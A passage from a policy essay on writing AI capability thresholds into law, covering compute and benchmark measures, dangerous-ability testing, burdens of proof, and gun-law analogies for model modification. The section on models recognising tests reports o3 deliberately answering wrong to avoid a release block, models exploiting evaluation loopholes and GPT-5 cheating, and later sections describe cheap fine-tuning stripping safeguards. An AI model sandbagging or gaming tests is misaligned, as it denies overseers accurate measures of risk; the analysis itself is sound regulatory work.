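| Who can check it | Anyone with the developer's or cloud provider's records | Anyone with the pretrained model and an agreed test text | Anyone with the finished model and the benchmarks |
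| How to stay on the lighter side | Stop just short, or distil a stronger model | Spoil some predictions, or postpone part of the training data | Hold back in tests, or report a low reasoning setting |
| Better pretraining methods | Missed | Captured | Captured |
| Better reinforcement learning | Missed, apart from the operations used | Missed | Captured |

A capability index is the closest measure to what lawmakers care about, but it is available last. Pretraining loss gives an earlier warning because developers can forecast it from smaller training runs and track it during pretraining.

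Loss is the hardest measure for outsiders to check. They can test a released model on public benchmarks, but most companies do not release the pretrained version or the probabilities it assigns to text. Keeping the test text secret, as OpenAI does when it tests on its own code, stops developers from training on it but also keeps anyone else from repeating the measurement. An independent body could hold the text and run the test inside each company.

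A law could also use both measures. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 140 for the index, a law that applied only to models crossing both limits would have stopped none of the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, while one that applied to models crossing either limit would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The second version is too broad for a ban, but it would work well for deciding which models to examine more closely.

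Kaplan prefers a set of measures to a single limit. He would track a capability index after post-training, test directly whether models can evade safety monitors, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion test belongs with tests for particular dangerous abilities. The research speedup measure would be hard to write into law because it describes a company's research rather than a model, and much of the evidence is secret.

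METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the difficulty. The evaluators had access to internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers could not check its reasoning. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors within the companies, which would let them verify the measures without publishing trade secrets.

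Companies could give any of these measures some legal force without a new statute. Dean and Larsen suggest that developers put their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, so that misreporting has legal consequences. A large frontier developer could also put a loss or index limit in its framework, and SB 53 would then require it to comply for as long as the limit stayed there.

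## Testing which side of the line a model falls on

A capability index averages over many abilities, so a law about one dangerous ability needs a test of that ability. Several AI companies already use thresholds for specific abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. To apply this threshold to a model, a tester has to decide what counts as a basic technical background, how much help is significant, and what the same people could have done without the model.

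### From words to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the forum's members test their models. A developer first asks experts how an attack might happen and where people usually get stuck. It can then run three kinds of test. The cheapest compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe enough. If the new model is consistently worse at biology, testing may stop there. Otherwise, the developer can test whether the model removes an obstacle that stops most novices, such as a lack of laboratory skill. In the most expensive test, novices work through a harmless imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it.

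Each of these tests has a weakness. Comparing old benchmark scores can miss a new ability, such as helping with laboratory work in a way that earlier models could not. Testing a single obstacle works only as well as the experts' choice of obstacle. A simulation's accuracy depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, and nobody can safely check that by trying both.

The tester also needs a cutoff score, and companies often don't publish one. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the company's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days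 for work done with an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the higher of Anthropic's two biological thresholds, but asks what number would have been high enough. Without such a number, the threshold is a standard rather than a rule, and the company applies that standard to its own model.

Next the tester has to elicit the model's best performance, because a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer restrictions. A biology test of Fable would partly measure the safeguards, so if the law is about what the model can do, the tester needs Mythos or a version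 with even fewer restrictions.

Finally, the tester needs a comparison group and a rule for which tools its members may use. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed year matters because, if the comparison group could use last year's model, each new model might add only a little help. Those small gains could then add up to enough help for novices to build a weapon, without any one model crossing the threshold. But the conditions of a fixed year get harder to reproduce over time. People who have worked with AI for years may do worse without it than people did in 2023, which would make the new model look more helpful than it is.

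In one scenario of the Mythos 5.2 exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Such guesses are weaker evidence than results from a control group working without it. The sample was also small. If the participants were a random sample of similar people, the 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion would be about 54 to 96 percent.

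### A score near the pass mark

Suppose a regulator decides that a model's help is "significant" if it raises novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. A tester gives 200 novices a harmless laboratory task and lets half of them use the model. Of the 100 with the model, 46 succeed, compared with 30 of the 100 without it, so the measured difference is 16 percentage points.

Another 200 novices would produce a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this variation, is:

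√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, in each direction. It therefore runs from 3 to 29, which includes the pass mark of 20, so the trial has not shown whether the model is above or below the line.

The table gives this result and three others under different burdens of proof. In every case, 30 of the 100 people without the model succeed.

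| Successes with the model | Difference | 95% interval | Regulator must show it is above 20 | Best estimate decides | Developer must show it is below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | −8 to 18 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 46 | 16 | 3 to 29 | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| 54 | 24 | 11 to 37 | Unrestricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| 66 | 36 | 23 to 49 | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

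For differences of 16 and 24, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the measured difference stayed at 16, the tester would need about 1,100 people in each group to show that the true difference was below 20.

The burden of proof also affects how good the tests will be. A developer benefits from small, noisy trials if the regulator has to show that a model is above the line, but has a reason to pay for a large trial if it has to show that the model is below. American drug law puts the burden on the company, which has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The same approach makes sense for permission to release a model with a potentially catastrophic ability. It would be much harsher as a rule for punishing someone, where the state normally has to prove its case.

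The confidence interval covers only chance variation in who took part. It does not account for a badly chosen task or a tester who failed to bring out the model's full capability, and either of these can cause a larger error.

### How companies treat doubt

Companies have sometimes taken the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model in May 2025 with its stricter protections against biological misuse. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

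Doubt was treated differently for a higher threshold in 2026. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model, so the remaining doubt did not move the model into the higher class.

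Under Google DeepMind's framework, testers set an alert threshold below the dangerous ability, so that a model can trigger a response before it reaches that ability.

The consequences of crossing a company's threshold can change too. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. The same test result could therefore lead to a lighter response than under the earlier version.

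### Anthropic's November determination

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

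Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means achieving that 81-fold increase in one year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software improvements would have to come two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doubling their output of ideas does not double the improvements. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After accounting for easy discoveries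 running out faster, she puts the required speedup at roughly ten times. Her figures are rough, but a law triggered by doubled productivity would apply far earlier than one triggered by doubled progress.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 after readers asked for clearer language, according to its change log. In August it reported that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, though it was "less confident" of this than before, as SiliconANGLE noted. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report as saying it was "plausible" that the company had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from the company's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, but the measurement was nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two.

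METR's own estimate, published on 5 November, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It is based on Anthropic's version of the capability index. As with the novices, the interval includes the threshold, so neither side could have proved its case. The choice of method mattered even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

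People who looked at this evidence disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought the company had crossed it by November.

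In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the card concerns one model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it will "observe or expect".

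There is a good reason to count expectations, because the research behind a faster pace is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast much less easily than a test score. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it had stopped METR from publishing.

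A statute that attached duties to "a model that meets the threshold" would have applied to no model on 10 November, so a threshold about the pace of research has to place duties on the company. The drafter also has to specify whose forecast counts and how far ahead it must look. Otherwise a company could avoid a duty by forecasting slow progress, or announce that it had met the threshold whenever it suited the company.

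### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

All of this assumes that a product behaves the same way during a test as in normal use, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. The official American emissions test runs a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. From model year 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the software reduced their effect, and the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

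American regulations already prohibited this. They defined a "defeat device" as one that makes emission controls less effective under conditions a driver may reasonably expect to meet in normal use. Exceptions applied, for example, where the official test substantially included those conditions, or where the engine needed protection against damage or accidents. The definition depended on the device's effect, so a regulator did not have to prove that an engineer wanted to cheat. Manufacturers also had to disclose such devices when they applied for approval, which Volkswagen had not done.

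The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure car emissions on the road. In 2013 they put portable equipment into a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test, but on ordinary routes the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit.

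Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels, the company admitted that it had used software to cheat emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency then accused it of fitting the cheating software to about 482,000 American cars, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had it. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

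Some of Volkswagen's later software cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception for protecting the engine did not cover emissions controls that would be partly off for most of the year.

An AI law could borrow the American definition and prohibit releasing a model that shows less of a restricted ability in testing than in conditions its developer should reasonably expect. The law would need an exception for safeguards such as Fable's refusals, and it would need to require developers to disclose them so that testers could switch them off. The European case is a reason to write the exception narrowly, because a developer could describe almost any drop in performance as a safety measure.

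### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody designed it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that models' awareness of being tested is "more prevalent than we believe".

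Some models have also deliberately underperformed on tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 learned that scoring above 50 percent on a chemistry test would prevent its release. In some runs it got questions wrong on purpose. The experiment was artificial and does not show how often models do this in real evaluations. But a law that restricts models above a certain score would create the same incentive, and a model might learn about the law from its training data.

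Testers can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged strategic underperformance unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The same review found many cases of cheating. Such checks become less useful if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, as Pachocki reported of OpenAI's models.

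A test result can be accurate even if the model detects that it is being tested. The model may try harder, as students usually do in exams. But a weak model and a strong model that holds back can produce the same score, so a low score proves less than a high one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, whereas after a failure the tester still has to rule out refusal, poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance.

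A simpler problem is that models outgrow benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the Frontier Model Forum listed as a common test, no longer separates the best models. Such a benchmark can still show that a weaker model falls short of the line, but not how far the best models exceed it. Developers then turn to evidence that is harder to reproduce. METR (2026) relied mainly on a single research task, a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher to conclude that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor.

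### Independent testers and access

Since a developer has an interest in the result, the obvious remedy is outside testing. Outside reviewers do reach different conclusions. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. But METR is a private organisation and cannot overrule a company or delay a release.

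Outside testing also depends on companies' permission. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment and could review and edit the evaluators' summary of their Mythos 5.2 tests, although METR approved the final text and took no payment for either. A law could give testers the right to publish their conclusions and let a regulator, rather than the developer, decide what must stay secret. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies.

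Access to internal models helps because a company's most capable model may not be publicly available. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined AI agents used inside the companies. Even in the deeper investigation that autumn, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

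A developer can still deceive a tester who has deeper access. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that METR's GPT-5 results were not misleading, but Volkswagen also answered regulators' questions for more than a year before admitting that it had cheated on emissions tests. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

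On-road testing caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions because a car pollutes on every journey. European regulators added such tests to the approval process in 2017. AI companies can likewise monitor what their models do for real users, which could expose a model that writes better code for customers than it did in a test. Monitoring works poorly for biological weapons, because almost nobody asks for help making one and a regulator cannot wait for someone to succeed.

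### Safety margins and retesting

A safety margin sets the working threshold below the dangerous level. In the trial of novices, the interval extends 13 points above the measured difference, so a developer required to show that the true difference is below 20 points would need a measured difference below about 7. That would restrict many harmless models. It would also miss a model that scored 5 but could have scored 40, because a margin based on sampling error does not allow for underperformance. Europe's first on-road limit instead gave manufacturers the benefit of the uncertainty. It allowed new diesel models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because road measurements are less precise.

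An easier way to build in a margin is to use an early, simple test as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute. Anthropic's policy suggests that it might be sensible to set earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with lighter duties. The early test would still have to distinguish between models after benchmarks have become too easy.

Retesting is necessary because results go out of date. METR observed an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Testers also get better at elicitation, so a model can turn out to be more capable than its first test suggested, even if nobody has modified it. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. That is practical for a model the company still controls, but a company cannot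 recall weights it has already published, even if a new test shows that the model is more capable than expected.

Repeated tests also give a developer several chances to pass. Suppose the line is 20 points, a model's true effect is 24, and the model is classified by a trial's best estimate. A single trial with 100 people in each group has about a 28 percent chance of producing an estimate below 20. A developer that ran three trials and submitted only the lowest result would pass about 62 percent of the time. The law should therefore require developers to register each trial before it starts and report every result.

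## Covering modification and conversion

A test result describes one version of a model. Someone who trains that model further can add a dangerous ability or remove its safeguards, and the new version may be prohibited even if the original was permitted. Gun law has a similar problem, because people can finish an incomplete gun or turn a semi-automatic into a machine gun. Legislators have responded with clauses that cover modification.

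### Restored, assembled or designed for conversion

California's definition of a machine gun, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee sets it out, closely follows the federal one. Besides working machine guns, it covers:

- weapons that "can readily be restored" to automatic fire
- the frame or receiver of a machine gun, which is the part that houses the firing mechanism
- a part designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon, or a combination of parts designed and intended for that
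- any combination of parts from which someone could assemble a machine gun, if one person possesses or controls them all

California adds any weapon that ATF considers readily convertible under federal law.

The role of intent varies among the items on this list. A single part counts only if conversion is its sole purpose, so an ordinary screw stays legal even if a conversion requires one. The words "solely and exclusively" do not apply to a combination of parts, so a seller cannot avoid the law by adding a component with other uses. The last item does not mention the designer's intent.

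"Readily" has no fixed meaning. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that a gun could be readily restored even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In 1980 a trial court in Washington held that guns could not be readily restored where the work needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment.

### Kits and unfinished frames

When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, few people could afford to make a reliable gun at home. Companies later began to sell kits of parts that customers could assemble. Some sellers believed a kit was not a "firearm", so they sold it without a serial number or a background check. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

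The US Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as any weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that applied both parts of the definition to some unfinished products. The rule did not ban these products, but it required commercial makers and sellers to get a licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks on buyers.

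Manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Act did not cover kits or unfinished frames, however close to complete. District Judge O'Connor and a federal appeals court agreed with them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by a 7–2 vote in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, based his analysis on one product, the "Buy Build Shoot" kit sold by Polymer80. The kit contained every component of a pistol, and in an ATF test, someone who had never seen it before used common tools to build a working gun in 21 minutes.

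He first asked whether the kit was a "weapon" as sold. "Weapon" is what linguists call an artifact noun, a name for something people make, usually for a particular function. Speakers often use such nouns for unfinished things when the function is obvious. Someone may call an IKEA table a table while it is still in its box, and a rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon.

Gorsuch took his measure of ready conversion from the Act itself. Congress had specifically included starter guns, which normally fire blanks at sporting events. A starter gun does not fire bullets as sold and is not designed to, so it meets the definition only because people can readily convert it. According to an earlier court decision, a person without specialised knowledge can do that in less than an hour. A kit that takes no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment to convert must therefore meet the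 test too.

The argument about frames was harder, because that part of the definition does not mention conversion. Gorsuch again relied on artifact nouns. He also pointed out that the Act requires serial numbers on the "frame" of some products that lack a finished or conventional frame, and that ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. He thought the challengers' concession that they had no "quarrel" with that older practice "all but gives the game away".

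In the decision, Gorsuch did not say how incomplete a product has to be before it is no longer covered. He compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap is left, and noted that few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. He did not have to set the boundary because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so one clear example of a covered kit and one of a covered frame were enough to defeat them. He also left open whether ATF could consider tools and instructions sold with an unfinished frame.

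Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about sellers who could not tell whether the law covered their products. For most of the duties, the government must prove that a seller knew the conduct was unlawful. For background checks, it must prove only that the seller knew the facts, although its lawyer told the justices that it would probably not charge someone who didn't know they were breaking the law. Justice Sotomayor was less worried, because a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify its product. Justice Jackson wrote separately that judges should ask only whether an agency has stayed within its statutory limits, not whether they would have made the same choices.

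### The dissents

Justice Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the statute. Congress included conversion or assembly language in the provisions on weapons, silencers and destructive devices but not in the one on frames, and he presumed the omission was deliberate. ATF had made the same point to a court in January 2021, when it argued that an unfinished frame does not become a firearm just because someone could readily convert it. Thomas also denied that a kit was a weapon, since nobody can fight with it until they finish building it. In his view, Congress had to name starter guns as an exception because the ordinary meaning of "weapon" did not cover them.

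He also worried about how far the majority's reasoning could go. People can convert AR-15s into machine guns, so if the law treats an object as what it can be converted into, millions of AR-15 owners could be committing a felony. Gorsuch answered that the machine-gun law is a separate statute, worded differently, and that the government had said AR-15 receivers do not qualify under it.

Justice Alito dissented on narrower grounds. He agreed that the Act covered the two products the majority discussed. But he doubted that a court should uphold a regulation merely because some of its applications are lawful, since almost any regulation would pass that test. He wanted the parties to argue the point before the Court decided it.

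The majority's argument about kits is stronger than its argument about frames because, for kits, it could rely on statutory text that mentions conversion and gives an example of how easy the conversion has to be. It had to reach the same result for frames from ordinary speech, related provisions and a concession by the challengers. A drafter who wants to cover unfinished versions of several things should repeat the conversion wording for each.

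### Eight factors and no threshold

The challengers returned to O'Connor with constitutional arguments that the justices had not considered. On 17 August 2026 he ruled that the regulation violated the right to bear arms and was too vague, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026). His order protects one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, but only for some of the company's products. It does not stop ATF from enforcing the rule against everyone else.

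TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) lists the eight factors that ATF uses to decide whether someone can "readily" complete a product: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, availability of parts, scope and feasibility. The list is not exhaustive, and the rule does not assign weights to the factors. O'Connor wrote that the test amounted to "guesswork and intuition", as quoted in The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

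A higher court may disagree with him, particularly since the starter gun gives sellers one clear point of comparison. But a new statute could easily fix the problem he describes by covering any kit that an untrained adult can complete in under an hour with tools from an ordinary hardware shop. Some manufacturers would then design kits that take slightly longer than an hour, but both they and ATF would know what to measure.

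### California's ban on convertible pistols

Converting a pistol to automatic fire is already a crime, and a part made only for that purpose itself counts as a machine gun. In 2025 California extended its restrictions to some unconverted pistols. According to CalMatters' summary, AB 1127 has barred licensed dealers from selling a "machinegun-convertible pistol" since 1 July 2026, with some exceptions. The definition covers semi-automatic pistols that have an internal part called a cruciform trigger bar and that someone can readily convert by hand or with common household tools.

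The ban applies only to pistols that meet both conditions. Dealers can use the mechanical condition to identify which designs to check, and manufacturers can avoid the ban by making their designs hard to convert. *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a fact sheet from Everytown, a gun control group that supported the bill, says that manufacturers can return to the market if they do this and meet the state's other requirements. It also lists exceptions for sales to police and for stock that dealers acquired before 2026.

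The law is deliberately over-inclusive, since most buyers of these pistols would never convert them. Its supporters accept this breadth because the state can watch a few thousand dealers more easily than everyone who might obtain a small illegal part. The California Senate Public Safety Committee notes that the state already allowed civil suits against gun companies that deal in "abnormally dangerous" products. But such a suit usually follows an injury.

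The US Department of Justice sued over California's ban on sales of Glock-style handguns the day it took effect (Zimmermann, 2026, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*). The suit also challenges the state's list of approved handguns (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). Within ten days, a judge had refused to suspend the law (Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). In late August, the state was still arguing that the ban did not implicate the Second Amendment (Edwards, 2026, *California AG Again Claims Second Amendment 'Not Implicated' by Glock Ban*). A court has also kept a similar Maryland law in effect (CBS News, *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*).

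### The variables in a modification clause

The gun cases suggest a list of things that a modification clause for AI should settle.

| Variable | Answers in gun law | Question for an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour for a starter gun, about eight hours in the 1973 case | How many days of preparation and training? |
| Skill | No specialised knowledge for a starter gun; a master gunsmith was too much in 1980 | A hobbyist, an engineer or a research team? |
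| Cost and equipment | Household tools in California; a $65,000 workshop was too much in 1980 | How much computing, and which training data? |
| Intent | Required for single conversion parts, not mentioned for an assembled set | Does it matter why someone made the change? |
| Who is responsible | The maker of a kit, the seller of a part, the dealer or the person who converts | The original developer, the publisher of a modification or the user? |

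An ordinary owner's ability is a sensible measure for pistol conversion, because each owner has to convert their own pistol. But if one expert modifies an open-weight model and publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it. A clause about published weights should therefore be based on what a skilled and motivated group could do, even if an ordinary user could not.

An AI adapter is similar to a gun conversion part. It is a fairly small file of changes that a user loads together with an existing model, and its developer can publish it without the model. A law that covers only complete models would miss an adapter trained to remove safeguards. The gun law's wording, "designed and intended solely and exclusively", would cover that adapter but not one that improves a model's Portuguese and happens to weaken its refusals.

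### One third of the original compute

The European Commission addressed modification in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the calculation is:

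3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25

A company becomes a provider if it uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify that model, but not if it uses 9 × 10^24. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company without the training figure therefore faces a lower limit for this model.

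The test can also miss the combined effect of several small modifications. Suppose three companies modify the model in turn, each using 9 × 10^24 operations. Together they have used 2.7 × 10^25 operations, almost as much as the original training, but none of them has passed the one-third threshold.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set fixed thresholds. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The table compares the two approaches for three original models.

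| Original training compute | European limit for the modifier | SB 1047 limit for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | None, because the bill did not cover the original |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

The European limit rises with the size of the original model, which makes sense as a measure of how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work. But it is an odd measure of danger, because the modifier of the largest model in the table could use 3.9 × 10^26 operations without becoming a provider. That is 39 times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk in a new model.

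The two texts also treat modifications below the limit differently. Under SB 1047, a lightly modified copy was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty to take reasonable care extended to the risks of such copies. In Europe, the original provider still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the model it released. Neither text gives a developer's or provider's duties to the person who makes a small modification, although other laws may punish what that person does with the model.

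### Why cheap changes escape

Fine-tuning someone else's model usually takes far less computing than either limit. Suppose the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has 400 billion parameters, and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19

That is about 1/400,000 of the European limit of 10^25 floating-point operations. The computation would cost about $34 at the chip prices used earlier for a full training run. The same person would need more than 4 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

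A small change can greatly alter what a model will do. In 2023, Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Original training is expensive because the model has to learn its abilities. If the developer has only trained the model not to use one of them, someone modifying the model doesn't have to pay for that learning again.

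A compute limit works better for changes that add a large new ability from scratch, because they usually take more training. Distillation, which can add a good deal of ability with little compute, is a partial exception. A compute limit can therefore help decide who should update a model's technical documents, but it is a poor test of whether someone has made the model dangerous.

President Biden's 2023 executive order instead described the result of modification. Its capability test also covered a model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent dangerous uses. The test would therefore have covered the original model in the $34 example before anyone changed it. But the order never defined "easily". Developers of covered models had to report to the government, so a developer in doubt could have filed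 a report. A ban with the same wording would invite the objection that O'Connor made to ATF's eight factors.

A statute could define "easily" with a conversion budget. For example, it could count a model as easily converted if five experienced engineers could bring it up to the restricted level in a month with $10,000 of computing. That much computing would allow about 7 × 10^21 operations, enough to fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model on roughly 3 billion tokens. The regulator would need to set the budget in operations as well as dollars, or falling chip prices would gradually make the test stricter.

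### Removing an ability before release

A developer can also try to limit what a model learns in training, so that later modification has little to restore. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That was still far above the 33 percent its predecessor had scored.

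Without the removal, the model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The reduction was probably this small because breaking into computers draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. If a law restricted models scoring above 85 percent on this test, the removal would have brought Kimi K3.1 Pro under the limit, even though the model was still much more capable than its predecessor. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can now train the model on the kind of material the company left out.

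Whether a removed ability stays removed seems to depend on how the developer removed it. One method, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained such models on some of the removed facts and then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so in the language of gun law they "can readily be restored". This result suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

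Filtering the data before training works better than applying safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text far better than models protected by methods applied after training. The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

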